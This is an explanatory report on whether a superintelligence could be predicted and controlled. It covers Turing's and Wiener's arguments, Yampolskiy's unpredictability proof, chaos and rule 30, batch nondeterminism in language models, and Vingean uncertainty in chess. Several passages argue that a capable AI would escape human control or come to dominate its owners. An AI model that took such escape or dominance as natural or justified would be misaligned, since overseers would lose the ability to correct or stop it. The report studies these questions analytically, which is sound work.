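# Reliability and superintelligence: can a machine more capable than its designers be predicted and controlled?

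## The dilemma and where it comes from

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual work. Since the first electronic computers, mathematicians and philosophers have argued about whether the designers of such a machine could predict and control it. One argument that they could not is a dilemma. The machine is either as unpredictable as a human being or a deterministic tool, which always gives the same output for the same input and internal state. In the first case, nobody can rely on it and it is hard to control. In the second, its intelligence is limited to what its designers knew how to build into it.

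Both halves of the dilemma appeal to ordinary experience. A brilliant employee has ideas that would never have occurred to the boss, so the boss cannot predict them. A pocket calculator is dependable but has no ideas. If the dilemma holds, no machine can be both as brilliant as the employee and as dependable as the calculator.

The usual meaning of "superintelligence" owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined it as an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because it could only play chess. Corporations and the scientific community do not qualify either, because Bostrom thought them too loosely joined to be a single intellect. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange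 Intelligence* quotes a later passage in which Bostrom gives two more examples of narrow superiority, calculators that beat people at arithmetic and bats that beat them at interpreting sonar.

The dilemma concerns superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but the US government now uses the term more broadly. An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The legal definition behind the new name covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, so it includes spam filters.

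Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, that it may not be possible, and that making today's models larger will not be nearly enough. This does not refute the dilemma, which is the conditional claim that if somebody did build one, its designers could not rely on it or control it.

### The argument, premise by premise

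Four premises carry the argument, and a different kind of evidence would sink each of them.

| | Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | A system that exceeds its designers will act in ways they cannot foresee. | A system that outdoes its designers while they can still say in advance what it will do |
| Premise 2 | Designers cannot rely on what they cannot foresee. | A system whose particular actions nobody foresees, but which does its job at a known, high rate |
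| Premise 3 | Designers cannot control what they cannot foresee. | A system that keeps surprising its designers while they hold its effects within chosen limits and can correct or stop it |
| Premise 4 | A deterministic machine that its designers fully understand can do no more than they put into it. | A deterministic machine, understood right through, that does something its designers did not put there |

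One horn, or option, of the dilemma is that the machine resembles a person. This horn needs Premise 1 to show that the machine is unpredictable, Premise 2 to infer that it is unreliable, and Premise 3 to infer that it can't be controlled. Premise 2 can hold in a case where Premise 3 fails. A dog on a lead, for example, is unpredictable and unreliable but easy to control.

The tool horn rests on Premise 4, which is meant to rule out the obvious solution of building something simple enough to understand completely. Premises 1 to 3 already imply that nobody could rely on or control a superintelligence, but Premise 4 provides another argument for this conclusion for a reader who doubts Premise 1. If designers fully understand their deterministic machine, Premise 4 limits how intelligent it can be. If they do not, they cannot foresee what it will do, and Premises 2 and 3 apply as before. An opponent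 of the dilemma therefore has most to gain by attacking Premises 2 and 3, because both arguments depend on them.

The alternative route also depends on the unstated assumption that designers cannot foresee what matters unless they fully understand the machine. The short form of the dilemma, "unpredictable like a person or else a deterministic tool", omits a machine that is deterministic but that nobody fully understands.

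Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) express nearly the whole dilemma in mathematical logic in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*. They start from Presburger arithmetic, a theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, in which a mechanical procedure can settle every statement. They argue that systems confined to such a framework are predictable but too limited for general intelligence, while any system rich enough for general intelligence cannot be fully predicted or controlled. They conclude that people should give up on perfect control and let many AI systems with different goals hold one another in check. But a proof that nobody can predict everything a system will do doesn't show how much people can predict, or whether that is enough for their purposes.

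### What kind of machine a language model is

Much of the current evidence on the dilemma comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these systems through deep learning instead of writing out rules for them to follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that developers connect simple processing units in layers and feed the network examples. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, known as weights.

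In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. A token is a word or part of a word, and a typical vocabulary contains 50,000 to 200,000 of them (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Given the start of a text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a text that "Berlin" should complete. A good model gives "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" an even smaller one.

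*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives an example of a single step in which a model predicts what follows "The dog chased". It assigns a probability of 0.659 to "cat", 0.242 to "ball" and 0.099 to "car". In training, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it would be about 0.42 if the text continued with "cat" and about 2.31 if it continued with "car". The algorithm changes the weights to reduce the total penalty over a body of text that Krishnamurthy puts at between one and twenty trillion tokens.

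The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained specifically to answer questions. In post-training, developers reward the answers that people prefer. For mathematics and computer code, where a program can check the result, they reward correct answers. Many systems also learn to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before giving a final answer.

When the finished model produces text, it usually draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. After "The dog chased" it would write "ball" about one time in four. It then adds the new token to the text, computes fresh probabilities and draws again. A setting called temperature governs how far the draw strays from the favourite. Each candidate has a raw score z, and with the temperature written as τ, its probability is

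exp(z/τ) ÷ (the sum of exp(z/τ) over all candidates).

Halving the temperature squares the odds between any two candidates, so the odds of "cat" over "ball" in Krishnamurthy's example, roughly 2.7 to 1, would become about 7.4 to 1. Developers could have the program always choose the most likely token, but *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) notes that sampling produces text that is more interesting, more varied and closer to human language. They can also limit sampling to the few most likely tokens, which keeps out nonsense.

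The randomness enters only at the last step, the choice of token, and developers can remove it. Everything before that step is arithmetic on the weights and the preceding text, so a model that always picks the most likely token is, in principle, deterministic. Such a model still does not fit the dilemma's picture of a tool, because its developers chose the data and the training procedure but not the individual weights, and they cannot tell from the weights what the model will write.

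### Turing and the infallible machine

The idea of a machine that outgrows its original instructions is as old as the electronic computer. In 1947 the mathematician Alan Turing lectured on the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), a computer then planned at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) identifies the audience as the London Mathematical Society and interprets the end of the lecture as a reply to critics of the idea of machine intelligence.

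Most of the lecture covers engineering, such as circuits for addition, punched cards, and the "instruction tables" that programmers would now call programs. Turing wanted these programs to keep checking identities that should hold if all was well, and to stop the machine if a check failed. Towards the end, he discussed the saying that computing machines can only do what people instruct them to do. He agreed that this was true in one sense, since a machine that does anything else has made a mistake. He also agreed that the machines were first meant to serve as slaves, doing only jobs that had been thought out in such detail that the user always understood what was going on.

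But Turing asked whether people must always use the machines that way. He imagined a machine whose instruction tables could sometimes modify themselves. After it had run for some time, its instructions might have changed beyond recognition while it still did worthwhile calculations. It might even be getting the type of result people originally wanted, by a far more efficient method. Nobody would have foreseen its progress when they put in the first instructions. Turing compared such a machine to a pupil who has learnt much from a master and added much more by his own work, and he felt obliged to regard the machine as showing intelligence.

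This was a thought experiment, but Turing hoped that a memory of a few million binary digits would be enough to begin real experiments in a limited field such as chess. The idea already fills the gap in the short form of the dilemma, because nothing in the description requires chance. The machine could be deterministic throughout and still become something its makers had not foreseen. Its method surprises them, though its results may be exactly the sort they asked for.

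Turing then considered the objection that there is a "fundamental contradiction" in the idea of an intelligent machine. In its mild form, the objection is that "acting like a machine" means being unable to adapt. Turing attributed this inability to the tiny storage of past machines. The more aggressive form draws on mathematical logic. For certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable or unprovable, so a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. A human mathematician, according to this objection, would look for new methods of proof and ought to reach a decision eventually.

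Turing answered with a plea for "fair play" for machines. Instead of leaving a machine silent on the hard cases, its builders could let it give an occasional wrong answer. Mathematicians also blunder when they try out new techniques, and their colleagues give them another chance, but would probably not do the same for a machine. Turing concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." He added that several theorems prove almost exactly that, but that they do not establish how much intelligence a machine may display if it makes no pretence at infallibility.

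Turing's claim in that sentence is narrower than it may seem. In his story, an infallible machine stays silent when it cannot be sure, and it is his opponent who counts that silence as a lack of intelligence. The claim also applies only to machines that never err. A machine that errs once in a million answers is not infallible, but many people would gladly rely on it.

Turing wrote about error again in the 1950 article that introduced what became known as the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in a written conversation. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) points to his remark there that learnt processes do not give completely certain results, since if they did, nobody could unlearn them. This connects error with learning, as the 1947 lecture had connected it with the search for new methods. In a more famous error from the same article, Turing's imaginary computer adds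 34957 to 70764 and gets 105621, when the sum is 105721. IEEE Spectrum's *Turing's Error* interprets this as a deliberate mistake to make the machine look human, in which case it is not evidence that intelligence needs mistakes.

### Wiener and the intelligent slave

Turing used the word "slave" for a machine that people understand completely, and thirteen years later Norbert Wiener used it for a machine that thinks. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins by rejecting this report's Premise 4. It argues that machines can go beyond "some of the limitations of their designers" and already do, which may make them dangerous as well as effective. Wiener thought people were wrong to assume that nothing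 can come out of a machine that was not put into it, and wrong to infer that they can always step in and change its course.

Wiener's evidence was a program that played checkers. It used the record of past games to adjust the weight it gave to different features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, Wiener reported, such machines could clearly beat the person who had programmed them. They were weak in the endgame and could consider only features listed in advance, but their tactics could be quite unforeseen. He took this to show that they had escaped "completely effective control" by their maker. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, since the programmer could still switch the machine off.

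Later in the text, Wiener compared machines to slaves. Slavery is bad because it is cruel, he wrote, but it is also self-contradictory. An owner wants a slave to be intelligent, so as to be helpful, and also subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He imagined that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his owner's actions instead of obeying his wishes. As machines work at a higher and higher psychological level, he warned, they come closer to dominating people, as the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had foreseen.

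Turing saw a conflict between intelligence and infallibility, and Wiener saw one between intelligence and obedience. A machine could have one of these problems without the other. For example, a program that makes mistakes in arithmetic but stops whenever its operator tells it to is fallible but obedient. Wiener's Greek philosopher, a slave, would be dangerous to his owner even if he never made a mistake, and probably more dangerous. Turing's remark therefore bears on whether people can rely on an intelligent machine (Premise 2), and Wiener's on whether they can control one (Premise 3). Wiener also assumes, as Turing's argument does not need to, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have wishes of its own, as a slave does, or something close to them.

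Both men also wrote in absolutes. Most owners and users need less than "complete" subservience or "infallible" answers, so a reader can accept both sentences and still think that a very intelligent machine might be obedient enough and right often enough.

### Which premises are in dispute

All four still have defenders and critics. The best-known advocate of Premise 1 is the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) defines unpredictability as the inability to predict precisely and consistently which actions a system will take, even when its goals are known. He argues by contradiction that anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as it is, which the definition of superintelligence rules out. He accepts that statistical predictions could still be better than chance.

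Yampolskiy's own earlier paper, *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), quotes an idea that challenges premise 2. "Vingean uncertainty", named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but confident of the result. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's next move but has little doubt about who will win. Those who stress this case hold that being able to foresee the result is enough to rely on the agent.

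A related dispute, which goes back to Turing, is about whether intelligence itself leads to error. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, argue that a machine with human-like intelligence will also have human-like fallibility unless it can say "I don't know". *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate* (2025) suggests that hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, may be an unavoidable consequence of intelligence.

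The disagreement over Premise 3 extends to the companies that build these systems. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires autonomy and open-ended behaviour, which inevitably bring a capacity for dangerous behaviour. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that any general procedure could certify that an AI system will act as people intend. It also notes that its worst-case results do not cover every restricted system, and those who think control is possible work on the systems these results leave out.

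Premise 4 survives in a modified form, in which the limit is the training data rather than the designers' knowledge. Barolo writes that a language model is fundamentally limited to reproducing patterns from its training. The checkers program Wiener cited counts against the original version, although Arthur Samuel, who wrote the program at IBM, replied within months that nothing had come out of it that had not been put in.

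## Determinism, predictability and reliability are different properties

A machine can be both deterministic and unpredictable, although the short form of the dilemma treats these as opposites. Neither property settles whether the machine does its job. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a paper from the European Union's aviation safety agency, defines determinism, predictability and reliability separately. A system is deterministic if identical inputs produce identical outputs. Its predictability is the degree to which somebody can make a correct quantitative forecast of its state, which a lack of information or too much complexity can limit. Its reliability is the probability that it will perform a required function without failure, under specified conditions and for a specified period.

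Determinism depends only on the machine. A machine is deterministic if the same input and internal state always produce the same output. The internal state matters because a calculator's recall key, for example, displays whatever number is in memory. Predictability also depends on the observer. Reliability depends on the task as well as the machine, so a paper shredder can be reliable for destroying documents but not for storing them.

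Philosophers have often conflated determinism with predictability. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described determinism by imagining an intelligence that could calculate the whole future by knowing every force and position in the universe at one instant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* quotes this passage and notes that Karl Popper still defined determinism in terms of predictability in 1982. It concludes that for people and other finite observers, the two are "simply not logically connected at all." A machine's designers are finite observers because they lack the unlimited information and computing power of Laplace's intelligence.

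### Predictable to whom

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) turns the dependence on an observer into a formula. It starts from the set of forecasting methods that an observer can afford, given limits on data, time and computing power. Each method assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes and pays a penalty when it is wrong. The unpredictability Q of the system is the lowest average penalty that any affordable method achieves:

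Q = min E[S(p̂, v)]

Here p̂ is the forecast, v is the outcome, S is the penalty and E is the average. The minimum is taken over all methods within the budget.

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast is always "heads, with probability 0.7". If the penalty is the square of the error, it is 0.09 when the coin lands heads and 0.49 when it lands tails, which averages 0.21. More computing power would not reduce this average, because the remaining error is due to chance. A deterministic system involves no chance, so its unpredictability would be zero for an observer with unlimited computing power, but it can still be as hard to forecast as a fair coin for an observer with an ordinary amount.

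Predictability also depends on how far ahead the observer looks and in how much detail. We can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, but not whether it will rain there on a given afternoon six months from now. Experience with a system can also make it more predictable to the observer, even if the system doesn't change. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) asked 20 crowdworkers what it means to feel able to predict an AI system, and one expected the system to become more predictable as they got used to it. Another questioned the point of having a system that was too predictable.

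Since determinism and predictability can come apart, there are four combinations:

| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | A pocket calculator | A chaotic system that somebody has to measure; rule 30, a simple pattern of black and white cells |
| Random | A casino's takings over a million bets | The average position of a spot of light thrown at random angles |

### Deterministic and still unpredictable

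A pocket calculator is predictable because anyone who knows arithmetic can work out what it will display. Its predictability still depends on the time and tools available. Few people could multiply 48,613 by 7,907 in their heads within ten seconds, but anyone with a second calculator could.

Chaos is the best-known reason a deterministic system can be unpredictable. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gives the simple example of squaring a number, subtracting 1.9, and doing the same to the result. Starting from 0.5, this gives −1.65, then 0.8225, then about −1.22, and the sequence never settles into a repeating pattern. If the number is the position of an object in metres, and the first measurement is wrong by one ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom, the forecast stays close to the truth for about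 44 steps and is useless after that.

More precise measurements extend a forecast only slightly. If an initial error e grows by an average factor g at each step, it reaches roughly e × gᵗ after t steps, so the time until the error is too large grows only with the logarithm of the precision. In the same paper's test, a forecast failed once it was off by more than 50%. A measurement a million times more precise extended the forecast from 49 steps to 74, which corresponds to a growth factor of about 1.74 per step, or about four more steps for each extra decimal place.

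The weather is an example of a deterministic system that can't be predicted far ahead. Heninger and Johnson (2023) write in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on historical averages. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites research that finds local forecasts can't extend beyond 15 or 16 days, however good the data. Both limits would also apply to a superintelligence.

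Chaos makes a system unpredictable to observers who have to measure its starting state, but a programmer often knows that state exactly. If somebody types in 0.5 and the computer always rounds the same way, it will produce the same sequence every time. Yet even an observer who knows both the rule and the exact starting state may have no way to predict the result except by running the program.

The standard example is rule 30, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram found in the early 1980s. It produces rows of black and white cells, one below the other, and is simple enough for a child to apply with a pencil. The colour of each new cell depends on the cell directly above it and that upper cell's left and right neighbours. If the upper cell and its right neighbour are both white, the new cell has the same colour as the left neighbour. Otherwise it has the opposite colour. A single black cell in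 a white row is followed by a row with three black cells, then by one with the pattern black, black, white, white, black.

The column of cells below the starting cell nevertheless looks like a series of coin tosses. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) reports 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones in the first billion steps, with no repeating cycle. A billion tosses of a fair coin would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. The software package Mathematica used rule 30 for many years to generate its random integers.

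Finding the nth cell of the column by running the rule takes on the order of n² cell updates. One of Wolfram's prizes is for settling whether there is a much quicker way, and nobody had claimed it by October 2026, according to the *Rule 30* page on the hobbyist website Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler. If no shortcut exists, rule 30 is computationally irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, define a system as irreducible if the fastest way to learn its state after a million steps is to work through all of them.

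Irreducibility is hard to prove, and failing to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists. Wolfram recalls that until the 1990s mathematicians assumed nobody could compute a distant digit of pi without computing all the earlier ones, but in 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to do it. Even if a program is irreducible, an observer with a faster computer can predict its result by running a copy that finishes before the original.

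### Predictable in outline

A random system such as roulette can be easier to forecast than rule 30. A European wheel has 37 pockets, of which 18 are red. A player who bets €10 on red wins €10 with probability 18/37, or about 48.6%, and otherwise loses the stake. The casino therefore gains an average of €10 × 1/37, or about 27 cents, per bet. Over 100 bets it expects to make €27, but the typical swing either way (the standard deviation) is about €100, and it loses money more than a third of the time. Over a million bets it expects to make about €270,000, with a typical swing of only €10,000, so about 95 times in 100 it will make between €250,000 and €290,000. The forecast improves because the expected gain grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the swing grows only with its square root.

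Averaging many random events does not always make the result more predictable. Suppose a lamp one metre from an endless straight wall repeatedly turns to a random angle facing the wall and flashes. Half of the flashes land within a metre of the nearest point on the wall, but a few leave the lamp almost parallel to the wall and land kilometres away. These rare flashes dominate any average, so the average position of a million flashes is exactly as scattered as the position of one. Heninger and Johnson describe a similar problem in chaotic systems. The statistics of simple chaotic systems are usually predictable even when the details are not, but in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

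Physicists rely on predicting a system's overall behavior without predicting every detail. *Prediction* (2010) estimates that an office contains about 10²⁵ air molecules, and notes that the path of each one becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The pressure in the room is still easy to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld investigated whether the overall behavior of computationally irreducible systems can also be predicted, testing the 256 simplest rules of the same kind as rule 30.

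They cut each row into blocks of N cells and replaced every block with one coarse cell, using a fixed scheme that discards information. They then looked for a second rule to govern the coarse cells. For every possible starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then coarsening had to give the same row as coarsening first and then running the second rule for one step.

Rule 146, which produces seemingly random patterns, passes the test with blocks of three. If a coarse cell counts as black only when all three of its cells are black, the coarse cells obey rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier. A run of nine black blocks between white ones must therefore shrink to seven, five, three and one, and vanish at the fifth coarse step. That step corresponds to the fifteenth step of rule 146, so anyone can work out this result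 without running rule 146.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules. The result is less sweeping than this number suggests, because nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can, was the only rule in the set with such a proof. The simple forecast they found for it, that a particular five-cell pattern never appears after the first row, is trivial. They pointed out that irreducible systems with nontrivial forecasts must exist. For example, if rules 110 and 128 run side by side as a single system, the whole is irreducible but the half that follows rule 128 is easy to predict. They could not coarsen the other 16 rules, including rule 30, and did not know whether more computing power would have helped.

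So a system can be irreducible in detail and predictable in outline, but the predictable part may not be the part people care about. *Unpredictability of AI* uses irreducibility to support its thesis that nobody can predict a superintelligence's exact actions. It also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's result, and concludes that much future safety research will have to find out what is predictable about intelligent machines. The standard example of Vingean uncertainty, a chess fan's confidence that the grandmaster will win, is a prediction in outline.

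### Reliable at what rate

A machine that fails every time is perfectly predictable. If a translation program returns a blank page for every text, its users know exactly what they will get, but the program is useless to them. Under the formula in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, a system that always produces the worst outcome has zero unpredictability, just like one that always produces the best. The paper therefore recommends balancing predictability against performance.

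Two machines can also succeed equally often but differ in how well people can foresee their failures. The same paper describes six hypothetical self-driving cars with the same average performance, 62.5%. Car A's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, so a passenger who knows the route can decide in advance whether to get in. Car B's performance depends in the same way on fog. With cars E and F, simple methods find no pattern in the failures, so passengers who rely on those methods can't tell which trips will go well. Car A's owners can make it reliable, despite its mediocre average, by learning which roads it handles well and using it only on those.

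A machine that makes random choices can also be reliable. Cryptographic software often searches for prime numbers with the Miller–Rabin test, which checks a candidate against numbers chosen at random. A single round passes a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so twenty independent rounds all pass it less than once in a trillion attempts.

These cases show that Premise 2, that designers cannot rely on what they cannot foresee, is ambiguous. If it means that designers must foresee each action, the casino is a counterexample, since its owners rely on a roulette wheel without foreseeing any of its spins, and could lose money if someone else foresaw them. If it means only that designers must foresee how often the machine will do its job, it is close to true by definition. But the dilemma then needs a stronger Premise 1, that nobody can foresee even the success rate of a machine more capable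 than its designers.

A defender of the dilemma can reply that the casino's odds are fixed by the shape of the wheel, whereas an AI system is continually given new kinds of tasks, on which its past success rate may not hold. This is a serious objection, and measurements of AI agents' reliability are more relevant to it than any definition.

### Why a language model can differ from itself

Lowering the temperature makes a language model's choice of token less random. In Krishnamurthy's example of the dog, "cat" is less than three times as likely as "ball" at a temperature of 1, but roughly 22,000 times as likely at 0.1. The formula for the probabilities divides by the temperature, so it is undefined at zero. At that setting, programs instead take the most likely token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding.

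The same question often gets different answers even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

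Rounding alone doesn't explain the differences, because a computer that always added in the same order would always make the same rounding errors. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) showed that many engineers were mostly wrong to blame graphics chips for running thousands of calculations at once and adding the results in whatever order they finished. In its test, the same large multiplication, repeated a thousand times on the same chip, gave results that matched to the last bit.

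The variation came from other users' requests. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. For speed, the software splits up long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and every later token is then based on different text.

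To measure the effect, He and colleagues sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Starting at the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city, so this difference was not an error. He and colleagues then rewrote the three operations responsible so that they added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical.

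The repair makes the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with a first deterministic version and 42 after one improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the method the same month.

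Whether the original server was deterministic depends on what counts as its input. Given exactly the same requests from all its users, it would have produced the same answers. But a single user doesn't see the other requests, so the server seems random to them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that answers can also differ significantly when the number or version of the graphics chips changes. In models that reason step by step, small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought and affect accuracy, much as small measurement errors grow when predicting a chaotic system.

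Because a deterministic model is repeatable, developers can reproduce a fault and study it. If they know the exact request in advance, they can also run a copy of the model on it and inspect the answer before the original acts. But people know the repaired model's answer about Feynman because the model has already given it. For a new question, they must either run the model or estimate from its record on similar questions. Changing a single word of a request creates a new input, and determinism does not limit how different the new answer may be.

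## Must a more capable system be unpredictable?

The weather, rule 30 and a busy server are all hard to predict, and none of them is intelligent. Premise 1 needs a kind of unpredictability that comes from ability itself, and Yampolskiy's argument by contradiction is meant to supply it. In *Unpredictability of AI*, the proof is only a few lines long. It has four steps:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
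2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Chess seems to support the argument that a more capable system must be unpredictable. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997. None of its programmers could have beaten him, so they can't have known all its moves in advance.

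### Does predicting a choice require the ability to find it?

Under step 3, anyone who can produce the right decisions is intelligent, however they produce them. A reader commenting on *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI safety encyclopedia Arbital, points out a problem with this. Anyone could, in principle, work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and arrive at the same move. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so at one position a second, a person would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its search. They would then have the right move but be no better at chess. *Vinge's Principle* allows for such cases, because it claims only that people who write a superhuman chess program give up the ability to predict its moves "without machine aid".

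Running a copy of the program on a faster computer removes the delay, and the assistant who runs it doesn't need to know the rules of chess. Yampolskiy could reply that the copy does the predicting and the assistant only reads out the answer. This reply defends the proof but not Premise 1, which is about designers, who can use computers to make their predictions. But a copy needs the same inputs as the original, and a system at work in the world receives emails, prices and sensor readings that nobody has in advance.

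Some decisions are predictable without a copy. If the world chess champion is in check and has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it with certainty. If a teacher asks two pupils to multiply 17 by 24, the better pupil's answer is easier to predict, because it will almost certainly be 408. More ability makes a system more predictable when a question has one right answer that the observer can work out.

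An observer can even predict a system's answers correctly nearly every time without having any of its ability. Suppose people repeatedly ask a superintelligence whether random 100-digit numbers are prime. Only about one in 230 is, so an observer who always predicts "no" will be right more than 99% of the time. But the observer doesn't know how to test a number and is wrong about every prime, the only numbers on which the superintelligence does better. The observer would therefore be useless to anyone who needed a prime.

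So the proof's strength depends on what "accurately" means in step 1. If it means "nearly always", the observer of primes is a counterexample. If it means "every time, on every kind of question, and without help", the proof is much stronger, but it shows only that nobody can predict every decision. Somebody might still predict all but a few. In a chess game of forty moves, an observer might foresee thirty-eight of the champion's moves and still be a far weaker player, because the other two won the game. Even this limited conclusion is important, since the decisions that observers fail to predict may well be the ones that matter most.

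Yampolskiy accepts that forecasts can be better than chance. He concludes that unpredictability rules out 100% safe AI but not safer AI, because people can make some predictions about the systems they design. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an observer's surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the observer and the system. The proof does not support this rule, and forced moves and multiplication are exceptions to it.

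### Vinge's principle and the chess forecast

Vinge came across the problem as a fiction writer, decades before Yampolskiy's proof. He wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* opens with his recollection of trying something similar and receiving a rejection letter from the editor John Campbell: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can tell readers that a character is a genius, but then has to think of the genius's ideas. One way round this is to spend a month on a reply that the character gives in a second.

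This grew into a general claim called Vinge's principle. In Arbital's version, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. The restriction matters because people can learn to play some games perfectly. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) gives the example of tic-tac-toe, in which even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategy. Yampolskiy also makes an exception for this game in *On Controllability of AI*, writing that people can check a tic-tac-toe program's source code and control it completely.

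Chess is too complicated for perfect play, so, by Vinge's principle, an observer cannot predict exactly which moves a player better than themselves will make. The observer can still be confident about the result, and this combination is called Vingean uncertainty.

Chess ratings put numbers on that confidence. The physicist Arpad Elo designed the system that most chess federations use. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

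E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Two equal chess players each expect to score 0.5 per game. The stronger player's expected score rises to 0.76 with a lead of 200 rating points, 0.91 with 400 and 0.99 with 800. A world champion rated 2,800 should therefore drop only the equivalent of one draw in about fifty games against a good club player rated 2,000. Someone who has never learnt how the pieces move could make this forecast from the two ratings, but could not predict the champion's next move, which even the club player would often get wrong.

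Yudkowsky uses a similar case in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) to ask what it means to believe that somebody is a better player. He imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G", and says he is too weak at chess to tell their moves apart. In any position, he would guess the same move for both, the best one he could find himself. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of the result, in which he gives a higher probability to positions that Kasparov has won.

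Premise 1 is therefore true of a strong chess program's moves and false of its results. The stronger version of Premise 1, which is about the success rate, also fails for chess because the designers can calculate that rate from the formula. The stronger the program is relative to its opponent, the more certain they can be.

### Surprise without noise

*Unpredictability of AI* quotes Yudkowsky's claim that the unpredictability of intelligence is "not at all like noise or randomness". Arbital explains the difference with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. On each turn, you estimate the probability that Deep Blue will make each legal move, and RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to your probabilities.

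On any single turn, you have the same expectations of both players, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue. Suppose that on every turn you assign a total probability of 5% to blunders, because you can't recognise them as blunders. RandomBlue then has only a 13% chance (0.95^40) of getting through forty moves without one. Deep Blue will avoid almost all of them, because it chooses each move for its effect on the rest of the game.

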